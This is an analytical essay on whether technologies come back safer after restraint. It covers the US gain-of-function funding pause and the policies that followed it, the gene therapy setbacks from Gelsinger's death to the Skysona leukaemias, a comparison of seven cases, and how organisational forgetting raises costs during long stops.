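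Officials expected to finish a new policy in less than a year, with six months for advice and three for writing. The pause lasted 38 months. NIH lifted it on 19 December 2017 and added another stage of review for the riskiest proposals (The Verge, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017).

| Restraint | Planned length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu researchers' voluntary halt, 2012 | 60 days | One year |
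| Federal funding pause, 2014 | Under a year | 38 months |
| Suspensions under the 2025 executive order | New policy due in 120 days | New policy took almost 15 months, and the suspensions outlasted its release |

### Three reviews in five years

Under the 2017 system, an agency within the Department of Health and Human Services had to refer a proposal to the department if the agency "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create, transfer or use a pathogen enhanced in a way that could cause a pandemic. A committee then weighed the risks and benefits and gave the agency nonbinding advice. By January 2023 the committee had reviewed three proposals, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Two aimed to make a pathogen more transmissible.

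There was no rush of new projects in the official count after the pause. But the count depended on what the agencies chose to refer, and GAO found that they had no standard for deciding what "reasonably anticipated" meant. The count could be small because little risky work was going on or because agencies were missing much of it.

This question became important after the COVID-19 pandemic began because of an NIH grant to the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance, which funded research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. NIH had decided that the research did not need the extra review. In 2021, NIH disclosed that one altered virus had made mice sicker than the original had, and said that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately. EcoHealth disputed that account. NIH said that the viruses were too different from the one behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic. Even so, the case showed that a rule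 can work badly when it depends on a forecast by people who want the experiment to go ahead.

The reviews were also secret. GAO recommended that the department define its terms and tell the public who did the reviews and how. The department had done neither by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

### A policy replaced the day before it began

The White House published a broader policy in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a proposal from the year before that had alarmed many scientists. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, gave the policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but disliked the continuing secrecy. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who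 worries more about obstructing useful research, also largely approved, which brought the two sides about as close to agreement as they had come.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace it and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH suspended more than 40 awards that summer and flagged 172 others for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among those suspended, many of them basic studies of how the bacterium works. The replacement policy missed its deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that the delay was very disappointing.

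The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in late July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and is likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen. A single independent body must first review any project that might fall under the ban, normally within 90 days. Researchers must state in writing whether their work qualifies, and the body may audit up to a quarter of those who say it does not. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

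Several of these changes fix faults in the 2017 system. One body will review proposals for the whole government, and somebody will check the cases that agencies do not refer. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy also replaces a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the consequences of the research. This makes it more like a performance-based rule, but reviewers have to predict the result of an experiment before anybody runs it, whereas a regulator can measure the noise under an aircraft. The policy covers outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", which is more guidance than agencies had in 2017 but still leaves a lot to opinion.

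In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch said the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how officials apply it. Gronvall thought it was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology would rather invest in safer facilities and training than risk banning work that helps prevent illness, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

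Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance. The work suspended in 2025 cannot resume until that guidance and the review body are in place. The policy does not ban privately funded research, and the United States cannot impose it on other countries.

### What the funding pause prevented

It is not clear that the pause made gain-of-function research less harmful. GAO reviewed 18 publications and reports and found none that identified an illness or outbreak definitely caused by such work. Seven of the eight experts it interviewed agreed that there was no definite case, though one of the seven thought a laboratory accident could have caused COVID-19. The eighth was convinced beyond reasonable doubt that gain-of-function research had caused it. The origin of the pandemic remains disputed, so the most important evidence about harm is missing.

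Estimates of the risk do not settle the matter either, because they differ by a factor of more than a million. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work on dangerous influenza in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird flu studies, replied with an estimate of less than one pandemic in 33 billion years.

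If each of the 11 projects that stayed paused was as dangerous as Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed, the pause prevented about 35 laboratory-years of dangerous work and avoided a 0.35 to 3.5 percent chance of a pandemic. That would be a very large benefit, since a pandemic can kill millions. But this is an upper estimate, because some projects were less dangerous, and postponed work is about as risky when it resumes unless the rules have improved. Fouchier's estimate of the risk is so much lower that, if it is right, the pause prevented almost no risk.

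The lost benefits are just as uncertain. Four of GAO's experts thought the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed.

### Why one pause led to rules that worked

The two pauses differed in how easily researchers could remove the danger and still do their work. Most users of recombinant DNA needed bacteria only as a tool for copying genes, and Curtiss's weakened strain could do that. In gain-of-function research, the dangerous property is often what scientists want to study, so they can't remove it without defeating the experiment's purpose. They can still make the laboratory safer or choose a different question.

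The 1970s hazard was also easier to test. NIH could give the bacteria to mice and see whether they became ill, and the results persuaded most sceptics. Experiments like that can't measure a one in 10,000 chance of a pandemic, and an accident-free record proves little about a risk that small, so the two sides can go on disagreeing for decades.

Another difference was who asked for the pause. The signatories of the 1974 letter were among the leading users of the technique and gave up some of their own experiments. By 2014 opposing groups of scientists had formed, and the government stopped projects whose leaders thought the risks were exaggerated. Berg thought timing mattered too, and said in 2008 that scientists and the public should agree on rules early, before companies dominate a field. The 1974 moratorium came before there was a biotechnology industry that could object.

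The gain-of-function pause produced the 2017 review system, which otherwise would probably not have appeared when it did. The better features of the 2026 policy are due more to COVID-19, the auditors' criticism and a change of government. The link between pause and rules is much clearer for recombinant DNA, because the letter called for the conference and participants there wrote the outline of the guidelines.

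Asilomar succeeded partly through good design, but also because the hazard turned out to be small, so NIH could loosen the rules and please almost everyone. If the mice had fallen ill, the guidelines would have had to stay strict while companies were forming and investors were waiting, and the agreement among scientists might not have survived.

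## Gene therapy after the setbacks of 1999 to 2003

The accidents that worried scientists at Asilomar never happened, so we can't tell whether the moratorium made them less likely. Gene therapy, which uses recombinant DNA to give patients a working copy of a gene, has harmed people. A volunteer died in 1999, and from 2002 some children who had seemed cured developed leukaemia. Regulators halted some trials, researchers redesigned the treatment, and doctors have counted the cancers before and after the redesign.

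### A death in Philadelphia

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited disorder in which the liver cannot clear ammonia from the blood. In September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him the missing gene inside an adenovirus, a relative of some common cold viruses. Most gene therapies use a disabled virus as a carrier because viruses are good at getting DNA into cells. Gelsinger received the highest of the trial's six doses. He had a severe immune reaction within a day and died of multiple organ failure four days after treatment, according to *Gene therapy for urea cycle defects*.

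Another volunteer received the same dose and recovered, and the reason for the difference is still unknown, according to *Cytokine Responses to Adenovirus and Adenovirus Vectors*. But there had been warnings. Two monkeys had developed a similar pattern of fatal liver damage in earlier tests, according to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the consent form left out the monkeys' deaths and that the researchers had been slow to report serious side effects in earlier volunteers. Gelsinger's ammonia level had also been above the trial's limit.

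In January 2000 the FDA stopped all human trials at the university's gene therapy institute. NIH asked other researchers about their adenovirus trials and learned of 691 serious adverse events. The researchers had reported only 39 of these promptly, as NIH rules required. Many of the patients were very ill, so the treatment did not necessarily cause the events, but regulators could hardly have spotted a pattern without those reports. Better rules might not have saved Gelsinger, because the trial would probably have stopped before he was treated if its researchers had followed the existing ones.

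### How a cure caused leukaemia

The leukaemias occurred in the trials that gave gene therapy its first clear success. Boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID-X1) are born without a working copy of a gene that immune cells need, and infections usually kill them in their first year unless they get a bone marrow transplant. From 1999, doctors in Paris and later London treated 20 children who had no matched donor in the family. They took blood-forming stem cells from each child's bone marrow, used a disabled mouse leukaemia virus to add a working copy of the gene, and put the cells back. Most of the children developed working immune systems.

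By early 2003 two of the French children had leukaemia, and the French authorities suspended the trial, according to *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy*. In *A Modified γ-Retrovirus Vector for X-Linked Severe Combined Immunodeficiency*, Hacein-Bey-Abina, Pai and Gaspar (2014) counted five cases among the 20 children. The total has since risen to six, with cases appearing two to 14 years after treatment, according to Briassouli, Marinakis and colleagues (2026) in *IL2RG-related immunodeficiencies*. Eighteen of the 20 patients are still alive.

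The mouse virus is a retrovirus, so it inserts its genes permanently into a cell's chromosomes. This is useful in a stem cell, because all its descendants inherit the new gene. But each end of the inserted DNA contained an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that can also increase the activity of nearby genes. In several children the virus had landed near *LMO2*, a gene that helps control the growth of blood cells and normally shuts down as T cells mature. The enhancer kept *LMO2* active, and the cell multiplied. *Insertional mutagenesis combined with acquired somatic mutations causes leukemogenesis following gene therapy* describes the London case, in which the virus was 35,000 DNA letters from *LMO2* and the leukaemic cells had also acquired other mutations.

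Such an insertion was close to inevitable. Boys in a later trial with nearly the same procedure received a median of 7.8 million cells per kilogram, with about one insertion per cell. For a baby of 8 kilograms that makes roughly 70 million insertions. Each cell has two copies of *LMO2*, with 70,000 letters lying within 35,000 letters of each, in a total of about 6 billion. If the virus landed at random, the expected number of insertions in this danger zone would be

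70,000,000 × 140,000 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 1,600

per child. The real number was probably higher, because this type of virus prefers to land near the start of active genes. Most of the treated cells die out without consequence, and leukaemia also needs further mutations, which is presumably why most of the children escaped it. But doctors could not hope to avoid *LMO2* by luck. They needed a virus that would do no harm when it landed there.

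### Removing the switches

Engineers solved this with self-inactivating carriers. A retrovirus builds both ends of its inserted DNA from the same stretch of its genome, so deleting the enhancer from that stretch removes it from both ends. The new gene still needs a switch to turn it on, so the engineers put a weaker one, taken from a human gene, inside the carrier.

Many researchers also switched to lentiviral carriers, made from disabled HIV. These insert themselves all along active genes instead of clustering near the start, where an enhancer does the most damage. *Oncogenesis as an Adverse Effect of Gene Replacement Therapy* (Petrova and Smirnikhina, 2026) explains that this pattern is safer, but an insertion can still disable a gene that suppresses tumours.

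Hacein-Bey-Abina and colleagues tested a self-inactivating version of the mouse virus in nine boys with SCID-X1, five in Paris and four in the United States. Eight survived, and the ninth died four months after treatment from an infection he already had when treated. Seven of the survivors grew new T cells from the corrected cells about as quickly as the children in the earlier trials had. The eighth needed a cord blood transplant. None had leukaemia after a median follow-up of 33 months.

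By itself this was weak evidence, because the leukaemias in the first trials had appeared at a median of 33 months too. About one child in eight had leukaemia by then, so the chance that seven boys treated with the old carrier would all still be free of it was

(7/8)⁷ ≈ 0.39

Hacein-Bey-Abina and colleagues therefore called the result preliminary. Their blood tests gave stronger evidence. The new carrier had inserted itself in much the same places as the old one, but far fewer of the surviving cells had an insertion near *LMO2* and other cancer genes. This suggests that the old enhancer had been making those cells multiply and that the new carrier did not. *Viral Vectors in Gene Therapy* reported in 2023 that the nine boys still had no leukaemia.

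### Cancers before and after

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of gene therapy* (Tucci, Galimberti and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison. It covers 406 patients in 55 trials of modified blood stem cells between 1995 and 2020. The treatment caused a cancer or a precancerous blood disorder in 21 patients, all of whom had received old carriers with the enhancers intact. Because the trials of newer carriers included different diseases, comparing patients with the same disease is fairer.

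| Immune disorder | Patients with old carriers | Cancers and precancers | Patients with self-inactivating carriers | Cancers and precancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiskott–Aldrich syndrome | 10 | 9 | 32 | 0 |
| Chronic granulomatous disease | 15 | 5 | 13 | 0 |
| SCID-X1 | 25 | 6 | 25 | 0 |
| ADA-SCID | 68 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 118 | 21 | 105 | 0 |

The difference is too large to be chance, and it appears in each disease except perhaps ADA-SCID, where cancers were rare to begin with. However, unequal follow-up weakens the comparison. Patients treated with the old carriers were followed for almost seven years on average, and those treated with lentiviral carriers for about two and a half. The median time for a cancer to appear was 2.8 years, and the longest was almost 15.

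Patients treated with lentiviral carriers had fewer cancers, but not fewer deaths overall. Tucci and colleagues estimated about 1.0 death per 100 patient-years with lentiviral carriers and 0.6 with the old ones, but chance could easily explain the difference. Most of the deaths had causes other than cancer, such as infection, bleeding or the disease being treated, and the lentiviral group included children with fatal brain disorders.

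### Skysona and the return of the strong switch

Skysona is a lentiviral treatment for cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the brain's white matter in young boys. Without treatment, most die or become severely disabled within a few years. Seventeen patients in the Tucci comparison had received Skysona, and none had cancer at that point. When the FDA approved it in September 2022, doctors had found blood cancer in three of the 67 boys in its trials. The count later rose to seven, and by July 2025 to ten, or 15 percent (FDA, 2025). The diagnoses came between 14 months and ten years after treatment. One boy died in connection with his cancer treatment.

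That is close to the 18 percent of patients who developed cancers or precancers with the old carriers, and the cause seems similar. Skysona's carrier is self-inactivating, but its designers wanted cells to make a lot of the missing protein, so they put a strong switch from a mouse virus in the middle of the carrier. Petrova and Smirnikhina conclude that this switch activated cancer genes much as the old enhancers had. Lentiviral treatments with weaker switches have not shown the same pattern. Two patients developed leukaemia after a lentiviral treatment for sickle cell disease, but investigators did not find that the inserted gene was responsible in either case.

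Skysona still helps many boys. BioNews' *Gene therapy for fatal child brain disease may cause blood cancers* reports that 30 of 32 patients in one trial had stable neurological scores. The FDA kept it on the market but in August 2025 restricted it to boys without a matched transplant donor. This seems reasonable, since a 15 percent risk of blood cancer is easier to accept when the alternative is a fatal brain disease. But Skysona's designers brought back a danger that researchers had understood for well over a decade, and researchers needed years of follow-up to learn how serious it was.

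### Gene editing and high-dose viruses

The first approved gene-editing treatment, Casgevy, does not use a virus to insert genes. Britain approved it for sickle cell disease in November 2023, and the United States did so in December. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, use CRISPR to disable a genetic switch that suppresses fetal haemoglobin, and return the cells. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. Patients still need strong chemotherapy to make room for the edited cells, and a few years of experience is too little to rule out late cancers.

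Other treatments, like Gelsinger's, put a virus directly into the body, but they usually use an adeno-associated virus (AAV), which provokes a weaker immune reaction and rarely inserts itself into chromosomes. Elevidys, which treats the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is one of these. In 2025 two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving it. AABB's *FDA Adds Boxed Warning for Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy* (2025) reports that the FDA then limited it to patients aged four and over who can walk. Doctors had treated more than 800 patients by then, so the death rate was at most one in 400. The rate was higher among boys who could not walk, who tend to be older and heavier and so receive a larger total dose.

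An Elevidys patient gets about 220 times as many virus particles per kilogram of body weight as Gelsinger did. The viruses are too different to compare their danger directly. Doctors have raised doses this far to reach muscles throughout the body, and having a safer carrier can encourage such increases.

Several reports since then have been worrying:

- In September 2025 a girl under four died about 65 hours after an experimental treatment for a severe brain disorder, Huxiu reports. She was the first patient to get it, at about half the highest dose tested in animals. Those animals had seemed healthy months later. When researchers repeated the study with a higher dose and examined the brains after three days, they found swelling, and one monkey died.
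- In August 2026 the FDA halted tests of a treatment for Hunter syndrome, an inherited metabolic disease, after doctors found masses on the spines of five patients (Alvarado, 2026, *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*).
- In November 2026 Novartis confirmed nine reports of tumours in patients treated with Zolgensma, its therapy for spinal muscular atrophy (McKenzie, 2026, *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*).

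The Zolgensma reports may be coincidence. If about 5,000 children received it, on average four years ago, about four would be expected to develop cancer anyway. There have been nine reports, but reports can include benign tumours, and doctors do not report every case. The girl's death is less likely to be coincidence, because investigators linked it to damage in the blood vessels that the carrier's new shell was designed to cross.

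These results cannot sensibly be combined into one rate of harm. Insertion cancers have become much rarer in the immune disorders, where doctors can make a fair comparison. For treatments given directly into the body, the harm per patient is probably lower than in 1999, but the viruses, doses and diseases have all changed, and new dangers have appeared that fixing the old carriers could not have prevented.

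### A slow recovery

New gene therapy trials did not surge when the halts ended. The *Journal of Gene Medicine*'s worldwide database listed 918 trials by January 2004, 1,843 by mid-2012 and 2,597 by late 2017. That is about 110 new trials a year until mid-2012 and 140 a year after that. Researchers had already been starting around 100 a year in the late 1990s, so the field took more than a decade to grow much beyond its old pace.

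Approvals took even longer. China approved an adenovirus treatment for cancer in 2003, but Europe approved its first gene therapy only in 2012, and the United States approved its first for an inherited disease in 2017. Several more followed within a few years, including Zolgensma in 2019.

In the years after the setbacks, DNA sequencing became thousands of times cheaper, HIV research supplied lentiviral carriers, and CRISPR arrived in 2012. But patients could not benefit from these advances until researchers had built treatments, tested them in animals and followed people for years. Investors had also lost interest, so money was short. *The deLIVERed promises of gene therapy* describes how enthusiasm for using adenoviruses in the liver collapsed after Gelsinger's death, while laboratory work on making them less toxic continued. The field's later growth looks little like the release of a backlog,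 because it came mostly from new tools that researchers proved one at a time.

### Tighter follow-up, looser entry

The rules improved most by requiring longer follow-up of patients. In 2000 the FDA and NIH began to require closer monitoring of trials, and in 2006 the FDA recommended 15 years of follow-up for patients given carriers that insert themselves into chromosomes. The maker of Skysona must run a 15-year safety study, and patients need a blood count at least every three months. Long follow-up is probably the most useful rule, because the cancer can take a decade to appear.

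Regulators have meanwhile made it easier to test and approve gene therapies. NIH stopped reviewing individual trials in 2019, on the grounds that the FDA and local committees already reviewed them. In October 2026 the FDA offered a framework for approving families of personalised therapies, in which different versions help different groups of patients with the same disease (Jensen, 2026, *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*). This makes sense for disorders with too few patients to test every version separately, but a fault in a shared carrier can affect every treatment that uses it. After the girl's death in 2025, the company also closed a planned Parkinson's trial because it would have used the same viral shell.

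Honest reporting is still not guaranteed. Gesund.at's *Gentherapie im Fokus* (2026) describes a six-year-old girl in China who died after an experimental therapy, and whose death became public only after journalists from *Science* and Retraction Watch investigated. On balance, the rules are better than in 1999, more because regulators now learn of harm and act on it than because they are stricter about which trials may begin.

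### What the halts contributed

The idea behind the repair predated the leukaemias. Virologists described self-inactivating retroviruses in 1986 and lentiviral versions in 1998, but these were harder to produce, and researchers saw no urgent need for them until the children developed leukaemia. Briassouli and colleagues write that the leukaemias halted many other trials and spurred the development of safer carriers. The effects of the accident and the halts are hard to separate because they came together. The accident alone would have given researchers a strong reason to change the design, and the halts made that change difficult to put off.

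The restrictions were also selective. In January 2003 the FDA suspended 27 trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells, then let them resume case by case within months. The French trial restarted only for patients whose transplants had failed, according to *Advancements in Hematopoietic Stem Cell Gene Therapy*. British regulators let the London trial continue but decided on each child separately. Laboratory work never stopped, and doctors kept taking blood from the children they had already treated. Those samples showed where the old viral carrier had inserted itself into the DNA of cells that multiplied, so Hacein-Bey-Abina and colleagues could compare the new carrier with it.

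A total ban could have led to more deaths. Ninety percent of the first 20 children are alive, despite the leukaemias. In a later European group, only about 70 to 77 percent of SCID-X1 patients were alive two years after a transplant from a poorly matched donor. The groups differ in many ways, but the old carrier may well have been the better choice for a child without a good donor. Europe approved an old-type carrier for ADA-SCID in 2016. *A case of T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia in retroviral gene therapy* (Cesana, Cicalese and colleagues, 2024) reports one leukaemia among 43 patients who had received it, and the survival of all ADA-SCID patients treated with such carriers.

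But under selective restraint, regulators also allowed the worst trial. From 2006, three years after regulators learned how the French children became ill, doctors in Germany treated ten boys with Wiskott–Aldrich syndrome using a carrier that still had its enhancers. Nine of them developed a cancer or a precancerous disorder. Self-inactivating carriers were already in development, and the first trial of one for this disease began in 2010. Regulators had good reason to let the SCID-X1 trials continue, because those children had few alternatives and doctors knew roughly how large the risk was. They should have been much slower to allow the same design for a disease where nobody knew the size of the risk.

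## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the seven restraints. It leaves out the Palisades reactor, which its owner closed because it was unprofitable.

| Case | Length of restraint | What continued | Why it ended | Growth on return | Harm per use | Rules | Did restraint cause the improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic flight over US land | 53 years so far | Military flights, NASA research | Executive order, repeal not final | None yet | Lower on paper | Better in type, doubtful in detail | Partly, but it lasted too long |
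| Japanese reactors | 4 to 14 years for those restarted | Safety upgrades | Separate approvals, need for power | About 1.3 restarts a year | Probably lower | Much better, checking less so | Partly, along with the accident |
| New US reactors | Decades, only partly restraint | Old reactors, design work | Demand, new laws and orders | Slow | Lower by estimate | Mixed | Very little |
| Gene-edited crops in the EU | Ten years, to 2028 | Better tools, sales abroad | New law | None yet | No known harm before or since | Better | Yes for the rules, hardly for the knowledge |
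| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | Much of the field | Agreed precautions | Very fast, with no earlier trend | Close to zero throughout | Good | Yes for the rules |
| Gain-of-function research | 38 months, then new suspensions in 2025 | Other virus research | New review policy | No known surge | Unknown | Weak in 2017, better in 2026 | Yes for the 2017 rules only |
| Gene therapy | Months to years, for some trials | Laboratory work, patient follow-up | Case-by-case review | Slow for over a decade | Lower in immune disorders | Better | Partly, along with the leukaemias |

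None of the seven cases shows clear catch-up growth, but only three are useful evidence about how fast technologies grow after restraint. Supersonic airliners and European edited crops have not returned yet, new American reactors have barely begun to, and the official count of gain-of-function projects is unreliable. Of the other three, recombinant DNA grew quickly, while gene therapy and Japan's reactors came back slowly. Japanese reactors generated 101.0 terawatt-hours in 2025 and are projected to generate 123.3 in 2035, according to Power Technology's *Japan’s nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026). That growth of about 2 percent a year would leave output at less than half its 2010 level.

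In every case, new rules have replaced the restraint or are due to replace it. Heninger, in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, calls this the "regulatory ratchet". Officials have a duty to answer new problems with new rules, but they have little incentive to repeal old ones. Heninger expects an exception only when a rule does such visible damage that the reaction is much stronger than the movement that won the rule. The US Energy Department's cuts to the rules for its reactor pilot come closest to such an exception. Slow growth in the other cases may therefore reflect the new rules as much as the lack of a backlog.

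### Three meanings of "came back safer"

When people say that a technology came back safer, they may mean that measured harm is lower than before, that engineers estimate it will be lower, or only that the rules now fit the technology better.

Gene therapy for immune disorders is the only case with a count of harm, because doctors recorded the cancers that occurred with the old and the new carriers. For supersonic flight and the reactors, there are only estimates of varying quality. Engineers can measure the pressure on the ground under an aircraft, and have done so at Mach cutoff, but nobody can measure a one in 2 million chance of a meltdown. For edited crops and gain-of-function research, the rules have improved, but there is no evidence that harm fell. Recombinant DNA also has good rules, but it did so little harm from the start that there was hardly any to reduce.

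Counts are so scarce mainly for a statistical reason. If a technology is used *n* times without harm, the true rate of harm is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. To show that it is safer than an old rate *r*, its users therefore need about

n = 3 ÷ r

uses without harm. The old gene therapy carriers harmed about 18 percent of patients, so 17 healthy patients would be enough if doctors followed them for long enough. Japan's old fleet had one serious accident in about 1,500 reactor-years. To show an improvement, the country would need 4,500 reactor-years without an accident, which would take the 15 restarted reactors 300 years. If Lipsitch and Inglesby were right about the danger of gain-of-function research on influenza, the same test would take between 3,000 and 30,000 laboratory-years.

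Counting the people hurt can therefore confirm that a technology has become safer only if it used to hurt people fairly often. If the danger is a rare catastrophe, a clean record proves almost nothing for generations, so the claim that the technology is safer depends on how good the risk estimate is.

### What else could explain the improvement

Some of the improvement would have come with time anyway. Better weather forecasting helped supersonic flight, and cheaper DNA sequencing helped gene therapy.

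The best way to judge a restraint's effect is to compare it with a country that faced the same problem without one. American nuclear plants made some of the same upgrades as Japan's without a shutdown, and gene-edited food has done no documented harm in the countries that allowed it. These comparisons are imperfect, but they suggest that the restraints improved safety less than a simple before-and-after comparison would imply.

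Chance can also make a restraint look effective. Governments often act after an unusually bad event, and the following years are usually better whatever anyone does. The clean record of Japan's restarted reactors could be this kind of luck. Gene therapy is an exception, because blood tests linked the improvement to the new carriers.

Officials could also have replaced some restraints much earlier. In 1978 the FAA already judged supersonic flights to and from the United States by whether their booms reached American soil. It then moved slowly even on airport noise, a simpler problem. It asked for information on supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed limits in 1990, and withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research. It tried again in 2020 but then worked on an international standard instead. If the agency had replaced the overland ban in the 1990s, supporters of restraint could have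 claimed much the same improvement after 20 years of restraint that they can now claim after 53 years.

Demand and politics often decide when a technology returns, so its return is not by itself evidence that anyone found it safe. The FAA's proposal followed an executive order and eight meetings with manufacturers and trade associations. The agency writes that the original concerns about sonic booms "remain true today". Yamaguchi reports that Japan restarted Kashiwazaki-Kariwa while a global oil crisis was adding to the pressure on its electricity supply. American companies want new reactors largely because data centres need power. With recombinant DNA and gene therapy, however, scientists and regulators examined the hazard before they loosened the restrictions.

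### The technologies that never came back

All seven technologies had defenders, and technologies without defenders tend not to return. This selection can make restraint look better than it was. Suppose governments restrain 20 technologies, and half of them become safer for reasons unrelated to the restraint. If governments later allow eight of the ten safer ones and two of the others, 80 percent of the technologies that return will be safer, even though restraint made none of them safer.

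*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, describes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. They include nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 30 or more nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up weapons designed to spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. If nuclear-powered aircraft had come back, they would probably have made the record of returning technologies look worse, because some would have crashed.

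Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which still need analysis. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember the weapons that states built and assume that the abandoned ones would never have worked. But the list may also include technical failures that had little to do with restraint. For example, Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, though poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation.

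AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has a narrower definition, covering only cases in which someone gave up substantial value because of harm that would have fallen on others. That excludes projects whose backers only feared losing money. However, its researchers find cases by brainstorming, asking people and reading related work, and then choose the promising ones, so well-known examples are probably more likely to be included. Both collections are about why people hold back, so neither can show what happens when technologies return. Maas's list could still be a starting point for a fairer test if someone separated the real restraints from the failures and followed each one to its end.

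The bias towards safe technologies may be modest in these seven cases, since demand and politics brought most of them back. The bias towards useful ones is probably stronger. A fairly dangerous technology with rich customers may return sooner than a safe one that nobody wants to buy, such as the AP600 reactor.

### Skills lost during a long stop

A company that stops making something gradually loses the ability to make it well. Experienced workers leave, others get out of practice, and suppliers close. Economists call this organisational forgetting.

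Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, measured it in Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed at first needed less labour for each new aircraft, as one would expect from a company that learns by doing. When orders fell in the 1970s and production slowed, the labour per aircraft went up again. Benkard explained this with a stock of experience that grows with every aircraft built but also wears away:

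experience next month = 0.96 × experience this month + aircraft built this month

A company that builds nothing for a year keeps 0.96¹², or about 61 percent, of its experience and loses the other 39 percent.

The effect on cost depends on how much labour experience saves. A traditional rule of thumb for aircraft is that labour per unit falls by 20 percent each time experience doubles. At Benkard's rate of forgetting, a manufacturer that stopped production for three years would keep 23 percent of its experience and need about 60 percent more labour per aircraft. After ten years it would need almost five times as much, though it would be unlikely to need more than a company starting from nothing.

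A technology whose cost normally falls 10 percent a year might be about 23 percent cheaper after a five-year halt if its producers forgot nothing. This estimate uses the split that Lafond and colleagues found between cost declines due to experience and those due to outside progress. If producers forgot at Benkard's rate and labour were the only cost, the technology would return about 70 percent more expensive. This is an upper estimate because labour is only part of the cost of most products, but it shows that forgetting can outweigh the progress made elsewhere during a halt.

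Benkard's rate may be too high. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas. They examined the cost of that company's MD-80 airliner and of the L-1011 around labour strikes. Costs rose slightly before and after a strike and then quickly returned to normal. They also built a model that included strikes, parts shortages, and grounded airliners, whose owners could demand parts from unfinished aircraft. The model matched the MD-80's costs closely and left a much smaller role for forgetting. They had no data on parts shortages for the L-1011, the aircraft Benkard studied, and used a substitute, so their result for it is less certain.

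A strike is also a mild test because it is short and managers kept the production lines going while the workers were out, so the companies stayed in practice. In a restraint that lasts decades, the managers leave too. If a company lost only 1 percent of its experience a month, a quarter of Benkard's rate, a three-year stop would raise labour per aircraft by only about 12 percent, but a ten-year stop would raise it by about 47 percent, which would still be a serious problem.

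If an industry loses skills during a pause, a sudden jump afterward is less likely, because a company that has to train people and rebuild its supply chain cannot use the whole backlog of advances at once. The delays at the Vogtle reactors in Georgia fit this.

Forgetting is also a reason to doubt that technologies come back safer. Inexperienced suppliers delivered faulty parts to Vogtle, and inexperienced inspectors are more likely to miss such faults. Regulators also get out of practice. The NRC had not permitted a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor for nearly 60 years when it approved the one in Texas. There is little direct evidence that forgetting has injured anyone, since Benkard and Kleiner measured production costs, not accidents. Still, the first units built after a long stop probably need closer inspection than later ones, even if their design has improved.

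### Where improvement followed

The improvement was clearest where people understood the hazard, research continued, someone could set a measurable limit, and a regulator could apply it. These conditions come from the same seven cases, so those cases cannot be used to test them. The conditions also do not guarantee success, since Skysona brought back a danger that gene therapy researchers already understood.

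Knowing the hazard means knowing how the harm happens, so that engineers can change the part responsible. Gene therapy researchers could change the enhancers once they had traced the leukaemias to them. NIH could use mice to test the suspicion about recombinant DNA, but no such experiment can settle the dispute over gain-of-function research.

Restraints that stopped use but allowed research did better than those that hindered both. The gene therapy halts allowed laboratory work and patient follow-up to continue, while Europe's crop rules made field trials difficult.

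A limit is useful only if it measures something close to the harm. A survival rate for weakened bacteria does this well, while the EU's count of edits does it badly. People must also be able to check the limit in daily use. Under the FAA's proposal, operators would have to demonstrate that their aircraft can stay below the pressure limit, and to have a way to keep them below it on ordinary flights. But the agency is considering whether to review only the method used for the demonstration. That would make the limit much weaker, because Mach cutoff depends on each day's weather.

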